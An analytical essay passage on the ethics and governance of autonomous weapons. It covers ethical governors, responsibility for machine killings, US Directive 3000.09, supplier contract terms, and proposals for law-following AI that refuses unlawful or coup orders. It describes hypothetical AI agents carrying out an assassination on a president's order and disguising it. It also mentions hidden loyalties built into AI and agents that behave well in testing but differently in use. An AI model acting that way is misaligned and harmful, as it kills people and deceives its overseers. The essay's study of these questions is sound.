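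He argues that a governor is technically unworkable because combat is too fluid for any formal system. He cites Gerdes and Øhrstrom, who concluded that a correct system would need a complete description of the relevant moral rules and of the situation. He also cites a thought experiment by Englert and colleagues in which a robot faces two options, one clearly better, and provably cannot compute which. They based it on the halting problem, the proof that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running.

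These arguments would also count against human soldiers. No infantryman has a God's-eye view either, and Arkin claims only that a robot might do better than an infantryman. Englert's group admits that its example is artificial. Fleischman grants that robots feel no rage, and that a robot could enter a room and shoot only at someone who shoots first.

His earlier paper, *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, suggests that a governor may salve the consciences of researchers who take the Pentagon's money. This is speculation about their motives, but the concern behind it is reasonable, since a governor can reassure people even if it does not work. *The Robots of Deon* (2026), a philosophy blog post, mentions reasons to give robots ethics "or at least pretend to do so", and pretending would be enough for a smoke-screen.

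Fleischman argues that robotic weapons protect the side that owns them and so make its leaders readier to fight. A governor might save civilians in each battle but help bring about more battles. Fleischman also asks why Arkin, who is so troubled by soldiers' conduct, pays no attention to the president and advisers who invaded Iraq. Arkin's design has a gap here, because the governor encodes rules on conduct in war but none on whether to start one. A fleet of these weapons could therefore follow every rule in its database while carrying out a war of aggression.

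Iraq is an awkward example for Fleischman, however, because by his own account the United States used few robots in the 2003 invasion and built up its thousands of ground and air robots afterwards. The case may show that technological superiority in general tempts governments into war, but it does not show that robots do, let alone robots with governors.

The remaining disagreement is about what would happen without Arkin's research. If a military would field the same weapons anyway, the governor can only help. If ministers, voters or engineers accept the weapon because it has a governor, then the governor is partly to blame for every killing by the weapon. Fleischman rejects the claim that such weapons are inevitable and points to the treaty against anti-personnel mines, which 162 countries had ratified when he wrote. He also presents David Parnas, a computer scientist who withdrew from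 the American "Star Wars" missile-defence project and published his reasons, as a model for engineers. Engineers are controllers too, since they can refuse to build the weapon. No later override can reverse that refusal, though somebody else may take the job.

### Whose decision is it?

The philosopher Michael Robillard denies that there is any machine decision to argue about. *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (Robillard, 2017) summarises the argument of his article *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*. He argues that a weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense only if it can respond to moral reasons and bear responsibility. If it is not an agent, its decisions belong to the people who programmed and deployed it. Those people have set up a decision procedure, and he sees no moral difference between running it as software and running it with an office building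 full of workers. If the weapon is an agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, but it may also have rights, and reprogramming it or sending it to war could wrong it.

On the view that a weapon is only as ethical as its controllers, a weapon can never really disagree with its commander. When a drone follows a built-in rule and holds fire over a cemetery, the people who wrote the rule months earlier are refusing the commander. A constraint can still be worth having, because it lets one group of people bind another, as legislators bind the police.

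Arkin would accept most of this argument. In *A roboticist's perspective on lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2017), he says that to a roboticist, autonomy means delegating decisions to a machine and does not imply free will. He and his colleagues also argue that responsibility returns to the people who designed, deployed and commanded the robot, because they controlled its beliefs.

Sparrow thinks it may not return to anyone. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There is no malfunction. Perhaps the machine calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. He considers who might answer for the crime:

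- The programmers can say that they warned the buyer of this limitation, or that a system which learns from experience will make choices they could not foresee. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

- The commanding officer accepted a risk, as he does when he fires artillery. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, he did not control the choice, and the more autonomous it is, the less fair it becomes to punish him.

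- Punishing the machine would require it to suffer in a way that people could recognise as suffering. Sparrow doubts that this will ever be possible.

He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too immature to be responsible for what they do. He argues that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death, and that killing enemies when nobody is answerable treats them like vermin. He therefore concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

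The argument applies to weapons that form their own aims. Sparrow accepts that the weapons of 2007, like artillery, did not do this, and Arkin's governor, which learns nothing during a mission, was meant not to. Arkin's group adds that tracing responsibility for human war crimes is often daunting too, so machines should not be held to a standard that human armies fail to meet. Sparrow has since moved somewhat towards his opponents. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he says that the ethical case for autonomous targeting, at least in restricted settings, is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged, though he still thinks that something about it is wrong.

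Robillard's answer to Sparrow leaves a practical problem. A reader replied under his post that even if somebody is always responsible in principle, so many people may be involved between training a learning system and firing the shot that no court could identify that person. Fleischman makes a similar point about large software projects, whose teams change over the years.

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, sides with those who blame people for what autonomous weapons do. He argues that such a weapon remains an object of its operator's will, however elaborate its learning. He also argues that responsibility is not a fixed quantity, so assigning some to a general does not reduce the programmer's. He judges each person's responsibility by their duty of care, what they knew or should have known, and their causal role. By these criteria, programmers always bear some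 responsibility, but only a little. The soldier who presses the launch button bears hardly any because he has little influence on what the weapon then does. Commanders and the politicians who put the weapon in the arsenal bear a heavy share.

Bellaby counts this against the weapons because it makes officers liable for choices they could neither control nor predict. But the same liability could help against a minister who rejects the weapon's constraints. Bryson wants responsibility to stay with operators and commanders, and observes that commanders would then have fewer scapegoats. An officer who expects to stand trial for whatever the weapon does has a motive to leave its constraints switched on, whether or not he believes in them. This works only if someone is prepared to prosecute, and the minister may also have a say in choosing the prosecutors.

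### The soldier who will not fire

A government that wants to shoot its own citizens has always needed people to do the shooting. Some of them may refuse, desert or change sides, especially if the crowd includes their neighbours. A ruler who knows this may never give the order. Autonomous weapons would remove that check, because a ruler could rely on a few loyal technicians instead. Human Rights Watch made this argument in 2012 and again in 2025, and Christof Heyns raised it in his 2013 report to the United Nations.

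The danger grows as the weapons carry out their instructions more reliably, so the argument does not depend on their making mistakes. Ordering troops to fire on a crowd is like the override in the earlier calculation, but with several hundred key-holders. Autonomous weapons could reduce that number to one or two.

Arkin could reply that the code forbids attacks on civilians, and protesters are civilians. A governor with honest settings would block the massacre. But the government that wants the massacre also controls the settings, including the definition of a combatant, and it can label the crowd as insurgents. A governor built for the battlefield would also apply the wrong law, because the policing of protests falls under human rights law, which is much stricter about killing than the law of war.

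Another reply is that soldiers are a poor safeguard because many obey. Bryson notes that basic training exists largely to make people very likely to follow orders. She recalls reading about Serbian soldiers who asked their parents' permission and then refused to fight in Kosovo, and whose families got them back in body bags. She calls them heroes and finds it hard to blame the comrades who did not follow them. A safeguard that relies on this kind of courage will often fail. Still, it may be the last one left where courts and parliament have already failed, and rulers have to consider that soldiers might refuse, even if refusal is rare.

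Robillard lists state abuse among worries that are "merely contingent", which depend on circumstances and do not show that the weapons are wrong in themselves. He is right about the logic, but people whose government would abuse the weapons are still in danger.

Alex Leveringhaus, co-author of *Robo-Wars*, argues that killer robots lack a central part of human agency, "the ability to do otherwise: not to shoot the target" (quoted in Shany and Shereshevsky, *Programmed to Obey*, 2025). A soldier may pity his target and decide not to fire. Leveringhaus wants to keep that freedom at the point where force is delivered.

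Shany and Shereshevsky, two Israeli law professors, raise an objection that would stand even if robots followed the law better than people do. They value the freedom that the law leaves a soldier not to kill an enemy fighter. Their example, taken from Walzer, is George Orwell in the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench in full view, half dressed and holding up his trousers. The law would have allowed Orwell to shoot him, but he did not fire, partly because he was a poor shot and partly because a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that autonomous weapons would always apply force to the full extent that the law authorises. Arkin's obligations to fire go even further.

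A soldier who is free to spare an enemy is also free to murder a prisoner. Shany and Shereshevsky recognise that anger and cruelty count against any argument from compassion, so they value the choice itself, whatever the motive. This makes their argument more consistent but less appealing. The man with the trousers presumably wanted to survive, so he had reason to prefer whichever opponent was less likely to shoot him. If that opponent were a machine with generous rules, it is not obvious why he should want a human instead.

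Arkin could also program some of the mercy. A military could add to its rules of engagement a ban on firing at unarmed soldiers who are running away. Shany and Shereshevsky would answer that a rule cannot cover the unforeseen or unexplained change of heart, which is what they most want to protect. But their definition of meaningful human control allows for a person who supervises the weapon and can intervene during the attack. Arkin's operator has a stop button and may press it for any reason, including pity. Whether that is enough depends on how many weapons he is supervising and whether he can see the details that would move him to pity.

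### Whose morality goes into the code?

Even controllers who want an ethical weapon must decide which ethics to give it. Bellaby considers a utilitarian program, which would weigh an attack's harms against its benefits, a Kantian one, which would apply absolute prohibitions, and one based on the just war tradition, which would differ from both. He argues that these theories have a particular cultural heritage, so choosing any of them is itself an act of domination by whoever programs the weapon.

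Arkin avoids choosing a moral philosophy by coding law instead. He and his colleagues accept the philosopher Peter Asaro's point that a robot following a fixed code enforces a particular morality, and they say theirs comes from international conventions. This is a good but incomplete answer. States that agreed on little else negotiated those conventions, and the rules are the same for both sides, whoever started the war. Shany and Shereshevsky describe that equality as deeply pragmatic, because rules that favoured the just side would collapse as soon as both sides claimed to be just.

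States have not all accepted the same conventions, and they interpret shared rules differently. The United States, for example, has never ratified Additional Protocol I. Bellaby describes "signature strikes", in which American forces attack unidentified people because their behaviour matches a pattern that officials link to militancy. A government that approves of this practice could write the pattern into its weapon's definition of a combatant, which a government that disapproves would say allows the weapon to kill civilians. Each government could truthfully report that its weapons had obeyed the rules built into them.

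Exports and alliances complicate the question. If one country sells another a weapon with locked constraints, the seller's interpretation of the law limits how the buyer can use it in war. The buyer may resent this even if it does not intend to commit a crime. If the code can be changed, the seller cannot be sure the weapon will still follow that interpretation after delivery.

The most promising reply is to code only rules that almost every state accepts, such as protecting marked hospitals and surrendering soldiers. Galliott and Scholz's MinAI uses a short list of roughly this kind, and no government is likely to object to it in public. But governments that bomb hospitals seldom defend doing so. They say the building was a command post, and MinAI lets them enter the same claim into the weapon's system.

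## The case for trusting soldiers and the chain of command

Armies control how rifles are used by training the soldiers who carry them, giving commanders lawyers, court-martialing offenders and answering to an elected government, rather than by building rules into the rifles. These arrangements apply whatever the weapon, so a soldier has the same legal duties when he activates an autonomous weapon as when he fires a rifle. On this view, an autonomous weapon needs to follow its controllers' instructions reliably but doesn't need moral constraints of its own, because the law already limits what they may order it to do.

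The best part of the argument concerns legitimacy. Somebody has to decide how much danger a country's own troops should accept to spare foreign civilians. Voters can remove a government that decides this badly, and a court martial can imprison an officer, but neither has that power over a contractor's engineer. The engineer also has to decide months in advance. For example, a hospital can lose its legal protection if the enemy fires from its roof and ignores a warning to stop. Troops under fire from that roof couldn't use a weapon built never to attack hospitals to fire back, even when the law allows it.

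Pfaff (2020), writing from the US Army War College, defends a version of this position in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*. He cites the lawyer Geoffrey Corn's warning that soldiers may come to regard the law as a fiction if they see it forbid tactically sensible methods. He also thinks campaigners ask too much when they want operators to have full awareness of the target area and the means to abort every attack. Soldiers rarely know that much, and they cannot stop a bullet after firing it.

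Pfaff would instead spread responsibility among everyone who buys, designs, builds, commands or operates the weapon. Commanders and operators would have to understand how the weapon interprets instructions, and be able to authorise or stop anything harmful it might do. Where nobody can intervene, they should use the weapon only if they can trust it to perform at least as well as human soldiers.

That standard is hard to meet. Pfaff describes software that some US units in Iraq used to pick safe routes for convoys. It once recommended a road on which attackers then killed American soldiers. Convoys had been avoiding that road because it was so dangerous, so the software had no recent attacks on record there and rated it safe. An officer who had read the manual carefully could still have missed this flaw.

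### Refusing orders and answering for subordinates

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, contains two legal doctrines that give the chain of command its force. The United States has not joined the court, but its military law on obedience to orders is similar.

Article 33 deals with the soldier who commits a war crime because a superior told him to. He is guilty unless three things are all true:

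- he had a legal obligation to obey;
- he did not know that the order was unlawful;
- the order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. In an American court martial, obedience is no defence if the accused knew the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. Lieutenant William Calley, who killed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, said he was following orders, but the court convicted him.

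American law also presumes that a military order is lawful, and a soldier who refuses an order can go to prison if a judge later finds it lawful. The duty to refuse therefore covers plainly criminal orders but gives soldiers little help with doubtful ones. Armies want it this way because they could hardly fight if every soldier had to be persuaded before obeying.

Under Article 28, a military commander is guilty of crimes committed by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or refer them for prosecution. The test is less strict for civilian superiors such as ministers, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

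No international court appears to have tried anyone for an autonomous weapon's attack, so applying the two articles involves some guesswork:

| Situation | The operator who activates the weapon | The commander |
|---|---|---|
| The commander orders the operator to activate a weapon set to kill everyone in a village | Must refuse, and has no defence if he obeys | Guilty of ordering the crime |
| Planners define every man in the area as a combatant and do not tell the operator | Probably not guilty, since the order looks ordinary to him | Guilty under Article 28 if he knew or should have known and let it pass |
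| The weapon mistakes a bus for an army truck, and nobody could have foreseen it | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| The weapon has already hit two buses, and the commander sends it out again unrepaired | Depends on what he knew | Unclear |

The last case is hard to prosecute under Article 28, which requires a crime by a subordinate, because a weapon cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors could charge the commander directly, but they would generally have to show that he meant to hit civilians or was practically certain that he would. Sending out a weapon with a bad record may be only reckless, which is generally not enough. A national military court could still punish him for neglecting his duty, but that is a much less serious charge than a war crime.

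The case of the secret definition is worse for the theory, because Article 33 depends on the person who receives an order being able to see what is wrong with it. An order to shoot prisoners in a ditch looks criminal, but an order to load a mission file and press start looks routine, even if the file contains the crime. Software can also support the chain of command. Arkin's responsibility advisor would help here, because it makes the operator read the mission's rules before he activates the weapon.

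Pfaff shares Sparrow's worry about deaths for which nobody is accountable, and thinks they could weaken the law. He compares the law to an office rule about arriving on time, which loses its force if people are habitually late and face no consequences. He admits that armies often fail to punish human offenders too, but in those cases the obvious remedy is to remove whatever prevents prosecution.

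### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense made this position official procedure in Directive 3000.09. The directive requires that a weapon's design allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the 2023 text does not define the phrase. The US government told other states in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander may exercise the judgment hours before the shot, when he configures the mission. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

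People inside the department have misread the directive. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who wrongly said in 2021 that policy required a human to authorise each engagement. In 2026 a defence official made a similar claim in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". People in the chain of command are supposed to supply the judgment, so they ought to know how much of it the rules require.

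The strongest safeguard in the directive is the senior review. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the US military. They must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stops or asks for instructions.

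A commander in the field cannot give an approved weapon a new kind of target without further review. A modified version must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from the original's. This partly addresses the worry that controllers will tamper with the settings. But the rule depends on how "substantially" is interpreted, and an officer who lowered the certainty the weapon needs before firing from 90% to 80% might argue that the change was not substantial.

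Some weapons skip the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets an operator selects;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people, such as the Phalanx gun;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, again against equipment.

The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary, Congress has since required the department to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

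Outsiders can't tell how well the review works. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed to FedScoop that no part of the department had triggered the full process in the roughly ten years since it began (*Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*). DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials would not say which weapons had been through it since. All three reviewers answer to the same secretary, so if he badly wants a weapon, their approvals may be no more independent than those of an operator and his immediate superior.

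Detailed testing rules require the services to test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, look for behaviour that nobody anticipated, and test again after software changes. The services must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct its mistakes, an ability that would also help somebody who wanted to remove a constraint. The training rules require the services to certify that operators can exercise judgment and follow the law of war, and to make sure that operators and commanders understand what the weapon can and cannot do.

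The tests mainly check whether the weapon does what the people in charge intend. The directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unlawful levels of collateral damage. A weapon that kills prisoners because its commander intended it to has not made an unintended engagement. The directive covers that commander only through its general duty to obey the law of war, and it leaves enforcement to the ordinary military justice system.

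This 2023 text may be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the policy.

Senator Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he feared a hurried rewrite would shorten testing or limit human judgment (Gallego, 2026). Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. That is a good reason to expect reliable weapons, but it doesn't show that commanders are scrupulous, since an unscrupulous commander would also want weapons that work.

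The directive restrains commanders far more than the secretary, who can rewrite it. He has to notify Congress of changes but does not need its consent. The Senate's 2026 defence bill would put some of the testing rules into law and stop the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't define that judgment either.

### "Any lawful use"

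In January 2026 the department applied the same principle to the companies that sell it AI. It issued three memoranda on 9 January, including a new AI strategy, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. They have 180 days to do so, according to Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a vendor's summary. A company that accepts the clause (often called "all lawful uses") cannot forbid anything that the law permits, including an autonomous weapon that has passed its senior review.

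The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also ordered the update of the directive, goes further by requiring agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. The memorandum justifies these requirements by appealing to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process down to the troops.

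Governments don't let companies that make artillery shells choose the targets, and there are good reasons to treat suppliers of autonomous weapons the same way. A supplier that switched off target-recognition software in the middle of a battle because its board disliked the war could get soldiers killed. Nobody elected the board, and the company might have new owners next year.

The case is much stronger against a remote off-switch than against terms that both sides agree to before the sale. A company that declines to sell software for a particular kind of weapon is not commanding troops, and the government can buy from another supplier. Anthropic, one such supplier, took its dispute with the government over these terms to court. The clause also removes only the supplier's restrictions, so the department could still install its own ethical governor.

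The memorandum defines the chain of command as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". Read literally, this means that an officer who gives an unlawful order is acting outside the chain, and a soldier who obeys him is not obeying the chain of command. Whether an order carries the chain's authority then depends on who decides what is lawful.

### Who decides what is lawful?

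Lawyers in the executive branch decide whether most military operations are legal. Many lawyers outside the government disagree with them about the US strikes on boats that the government says were smuggling drugs. The first strike, on 2 September 2025, killed 11 people in the Caribbean, and the strikes had killed more than 100 by the end of that year. They test the chain of command on its own because, as far as is publicly known, people rather than autonomous weapons chose the targets.

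The administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which it had designated terrorist organisations. It treats the crews as unlawful combatants, argues that the drugs kill many thousands of Americans, and says its lawyers approved the strikes. It can also point out that the Senate voted 51 to 48 in October 2025 against a resolution to stop them. Critics, including the UN's human rights chief, reply that smuggling is a crime, not an armed attack. If they are right, there is no armed conflict, so the law of war does not permit killing the crews and the strikes are unlawful killings.

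The critics have the stronger legal argument, but a drone pilot is poorly placed to settle the question. Whether an armed conflict exists depends on facts about organised violence and on legal opinions he may never see. An order to sink a boat looks the same to him whether or not there is an armed conflict, so the rule on manifestly unlawful orders is little help. A weapon with a governor would do no better, because somebody would have entered the crews as combatants.

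The dispute over the follow-up strike on 2 September should have been easier to settle. Two men survived the first missile and were holding on to the wreckage when US forces attacked again and killed them. Even in an armed conflict, the law protects shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order.

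The Washington Post reported in November 2025 that Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everybody on board. Hegseth denied it and said he had not seen any survivors. The White House said that Admiral Frank Bradley had acted within his authority and the law in ordering the second strike, and that its purpose was to destroy the boat. Bradley told members of Congress he had received no order to kill everyone. Some who watched the video were appalled. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, said the survivors had been trying to right a boat loaded with drugs and were still in the fight.

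A person in the water loses protection if he keeps fighting, so Cotton's defence is a real legal argument, though a strained one for two men on a capsized hull. It is also hard to reconcile with the US response in October, when US forces picked up two survivors of another strike and sent them home to Ecuador and Colombia. An operator who hesitated on the day of the earlier strike would have had an admiral telling him that the target was the boat. The event was very close to the manual's own example, yet people still disputed whether anyone had done wrong, which is worrying for the chain of command.

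Soldiers in doubt are supposed to ask a lawyer. In February 2025 Hegseth moved to replace the most senior uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks to the commander-in-chief's orders. He has since complained that overbearing rules of engagement tie soldiers' hands. The administration answers, correctly, that elected leaders may choose their advisers and that rules of engagement can be looser than they were and still be lawful. But the system relies on lawyers being willing to say no, and those who have watched this happen may be slower to do so.

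In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, released a video telling service members that they must refuse illegal orders. The law does require this. Trump called the video seditious behaviour, punishable by death, although his press secretary said he did not want to execute anyone. Hegseth censured one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, and began proceedings to reduce his rank as a retired Navy captain. Hegseth argued that the video named no unlawful order and undermined discipline by encouraging troops to doubt their orders. A federal judge blocked the punishment in February 2026 while Kelly's lawsuit continued.

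Hegseth's argument has some merit. A vague warning could lead a nervous private to refuse a lawful order, and he would be the one to face a court martial. The natural remedy would have been to explain to troops which orders they must refuse. Trying to punish a senator for restating the duty to refuse unlawful orders is more likely to teach them that mentioning it is dangerous.

The remaining check is voters, who need to know what their government is doing. The legal opinion behind the boat strikes was classified. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public, and the new text says future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon responded that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

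Congress may have less say than the theory assumes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans to put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters by October 2027. Such a command needs legislation, but according to the memo, if Congress does not provide it, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

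## The case for machines that refuse their controllers

A government that replaces its soldiers with autonomous weapons loses the people who had a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. Under the fourth position, the weapons would have to refuse such orders instead, and no single controller, however senior, could override a refusal.

Arkin also thinks a robot may refuse an unethical order, but he worries mostly about frightened or angry soldiers. Supporters of the fourth position worry about presidents, ministers and generals, who could usually find someone to turn the second override key.

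### Law-following AI

Legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make the fullest version of this case in *Law-Following AI*. They argue that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for, "but only within the bounds of the law". They define an AI agent as software that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They leave out robots because robotics has advanced more slowly, but they think AI agents working for governments might operate military drones, so the argument extends fairly easily to weapons.

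They contrast this agent with an "AI henchman", which is equally loyal but breaks the law whenever that would serve its employer. Like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit, a henchman obeys a law if breaking it would get its employer into trouble. If the employer cannot be prosecuted, the henchman has very little reason to obey the law.

Their military example takes place in 2032. A president struggling to win re-election wants her opponent dead. She sends a secret order, through an AI adviser, to a team of military AI agents that specialise in dangerous cyber operations. The agents learn that he will cross a bridge in Michigan in a self-driving bus. They take control of the bus and steer it off the bridge, killing everyone on board, and disguise the attack as the work of foreign hackers.

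A human officer would have had a legal duty to refuse that order and good reason to fear prison if he obeyed. The president might have less to fear. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents immunity from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers, and the dissenting justices thought this could cover an assassination by the military. Other lawyers dispute that reading. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a president needs only enough confidence in the dissenters' reading to risk giving the order, and that the order would be unlawful even if nobody could prosecute her.

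O'Keefe and colleagues think large language models have made hard-coded rules like those in Arkin's governor unnecessary, because the models can read a statute directly. An AI agent would look up the relevant law, reason about whether the order breaks it, and consult a human lawyer in hard cases. The agent would have to reach a minimum score on a test of whether it follows the law before a government could use it in a sensitive role.

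This removes the step of translating law into code, where the cemetery rule became stricter than the law it was based on. It also makes the system less predictable than the governor, because nobody can know in advance what legal judgments a language model will make.

The evidence that models can reason about law was mixed when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote. In one set of tests, GPT-4, a model from 2023, applied legal rules correctly to given facts 82.2% of the time, but models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. Models have improved a lot since, and the argument relies on that trend. However, the models in these tests were given the facts, while a weapon has to work them out from camera images.

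O'Keefe and colleagues also have an answer to the problem that belief in a rule is hard to verify. They borrow from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who described an "internal point of view" from which people treat rules as binding and not just as threats of punishment. O'Keefe and colleagues say an AI agent could be designed to behave like someone with this attitude, whether or not it has any beliefs.

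That would be enough for the purpose if engineers could do it reliably. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current training methods often fail and give no strong guarantee that an advanced agent will follow the law. An agent might also behave well in testing but differently in use. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) critically examines the proposal on technical and legal grounds. The field is young, and more than forty scholars met to work on it in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without claiming that they agreed.

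### The argument from coups

Even a dictator depends on willing soldiers, on civil servants to run the government and on workers to keep the economy going. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace all of them with systems loyal to one person. It also warns that somebody might build a hidden loyalty into AI systems, and that a few people might get exclusive access to the most capable ones.

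The forum summary *AI-enabled coups* identifies the military as the greatest concern. It predicts that armed forces will be cautious about fully autonomous systems, but argues that competition could easily push them to adopt them before the safeguards are ready.

The argument is about AI much more capable than anything now in service. An autonomous drone still needs people to fuel, arm and repair it, and those people can refuse. But the danger would begin before a ruler had replaced them all, as soon as he had enough weapons to frighten the rest.

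A Future of Life Institute podcast with Davidson describes a remedy close to law-following AI, in which the machines would follow the law instead of the president's commands and report suspicious activity to several powerful people. Reporting goes further than refusal because it warns others about a general who, once refused, could otherwise quietly look for another weapon. But if a weapon mistook an exercise for a coup and reported it to the opposition, the report could start the crisis it was meant to prevent.

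Davidson and colleagues also advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, because copies of the same program will tend to respond to an order in the same way, so that nearly all of them refuse or nearly none do. Soldiers' responses will vary more because they differ in their courage and politics.

Whether more suppliers help depends on what the plotters need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each supplier's weapons have a 70% chance of refusing to join a coup, independently of the others:

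| Number of suppliers | Chance of success if the plot needs every supplier's weapons | Chance of success if the plot needs only one supplier's weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 51% |
| 3 | 3% | 66% |

If one fleet of drones is enough to seize the capital, each extra supplier gives the plotters another chance. The right-hand column overstates the risk if the other fleets would defend the government, but somebody has to be able to order them to, and that person may be one of the plotters. Buying from several suppliers therefore works best when no single supplier's weapons could seize the capital.

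### Automating the rule of law

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh makes a more optimistic case for a similar conclusion in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016). He argues that the point of the rule of law is for people to live under principles that officials apply impartially. Officials are biased, tired and weak-willed, and nobody can redesign them, but engineers could build machines without these failings. He concludes that anyone who values the rule of law should want machines to make, administer and enforce law as far as possible, including the law of war.

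The obvious objection is that the engineers are biased too. MacIntosh answers that they work without time pressure, away from the fighting, and that colleagues, overseers and interest groups with different outlooks check their work. This is a fair point about an open society in peacetime, but it is much less reassuring about a secret weapons programme, where the only people checking may work for the same minister as the engineers.

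MacIntosh gives the example of a foreign power that wants to help one side in a civil war but fears that its allies would use the weapons for revenge. It could send autonomous weapons that it had programmed to fight the war without joining in the reprisals. He does not discuss a robot that refuses its commander, but this example is close to one, because the allies could not make the weapons carry out a massacre. The allies might not call this the rule of law, though, because a foreign government would decide whom the weapons may kill in their country, and they would have to trust that government to be impartial.

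MacIntosh recognises that his argument fits some views of law better than others. If law consists of clear rules, a machine can apply them. If it consists of ambiguous rules that lawyers are always arguing over, a question may have several defensible answers. In that case, he suggests, a machine could pick one of the answers at random and then build an argument for it from statutes and past cases. He thinks the results might be as good as those courts produce now.

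That might be tolerable in a contract dispute, but in the dispute over the US boat strikes it would mean that whether the crews were lawful targets depended on a random number.

He also thinks anyone who understands the law knows that breaking it is sometimes right, so a machine that obeyed it blindly would not fully understand it. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise accept that an agent may sometimes have to take a legal risk. This is sensible for human beings but awkward for the fourth position, because a weapon that can conclude that a law does not apply in a particular case might conclude the same about the law against killing prisoners.

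### The soldier in Claude's constitution

The AI company Anthropic has adopted a version of this idea for its own models. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it wants its models to have. The constitution says that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people to cooperate, and that Claude should think of itself as one of those people. It says Claude should refuse to help with such a seizure, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic asks it to help.

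The constitution rests this refusal on more than law, because laws may fail to prevent a seizure of power or may change to permit one. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to the developer's values. They cite Google's attempt in 2024 to make Gemini's pictures more diverse, which led it to produce racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Critics accused the company of imposing its employees' politics. The public would presumably object far more to a weapon that followed its manufacturer's politics. Laws at least come from a legislature that voters can replace.

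But a law-following weapon offers less protection against a ruler who controls the legislature. He could pass an emergency law that allowed troops to shoot anyone breaking a curfew. To refuse, the weapon would then need a higher law, such as a constitution or a human rights treaty. A weapon with its own values could refuse without one, but it could also refuse to obey a decent government whose policies its makers disliked.

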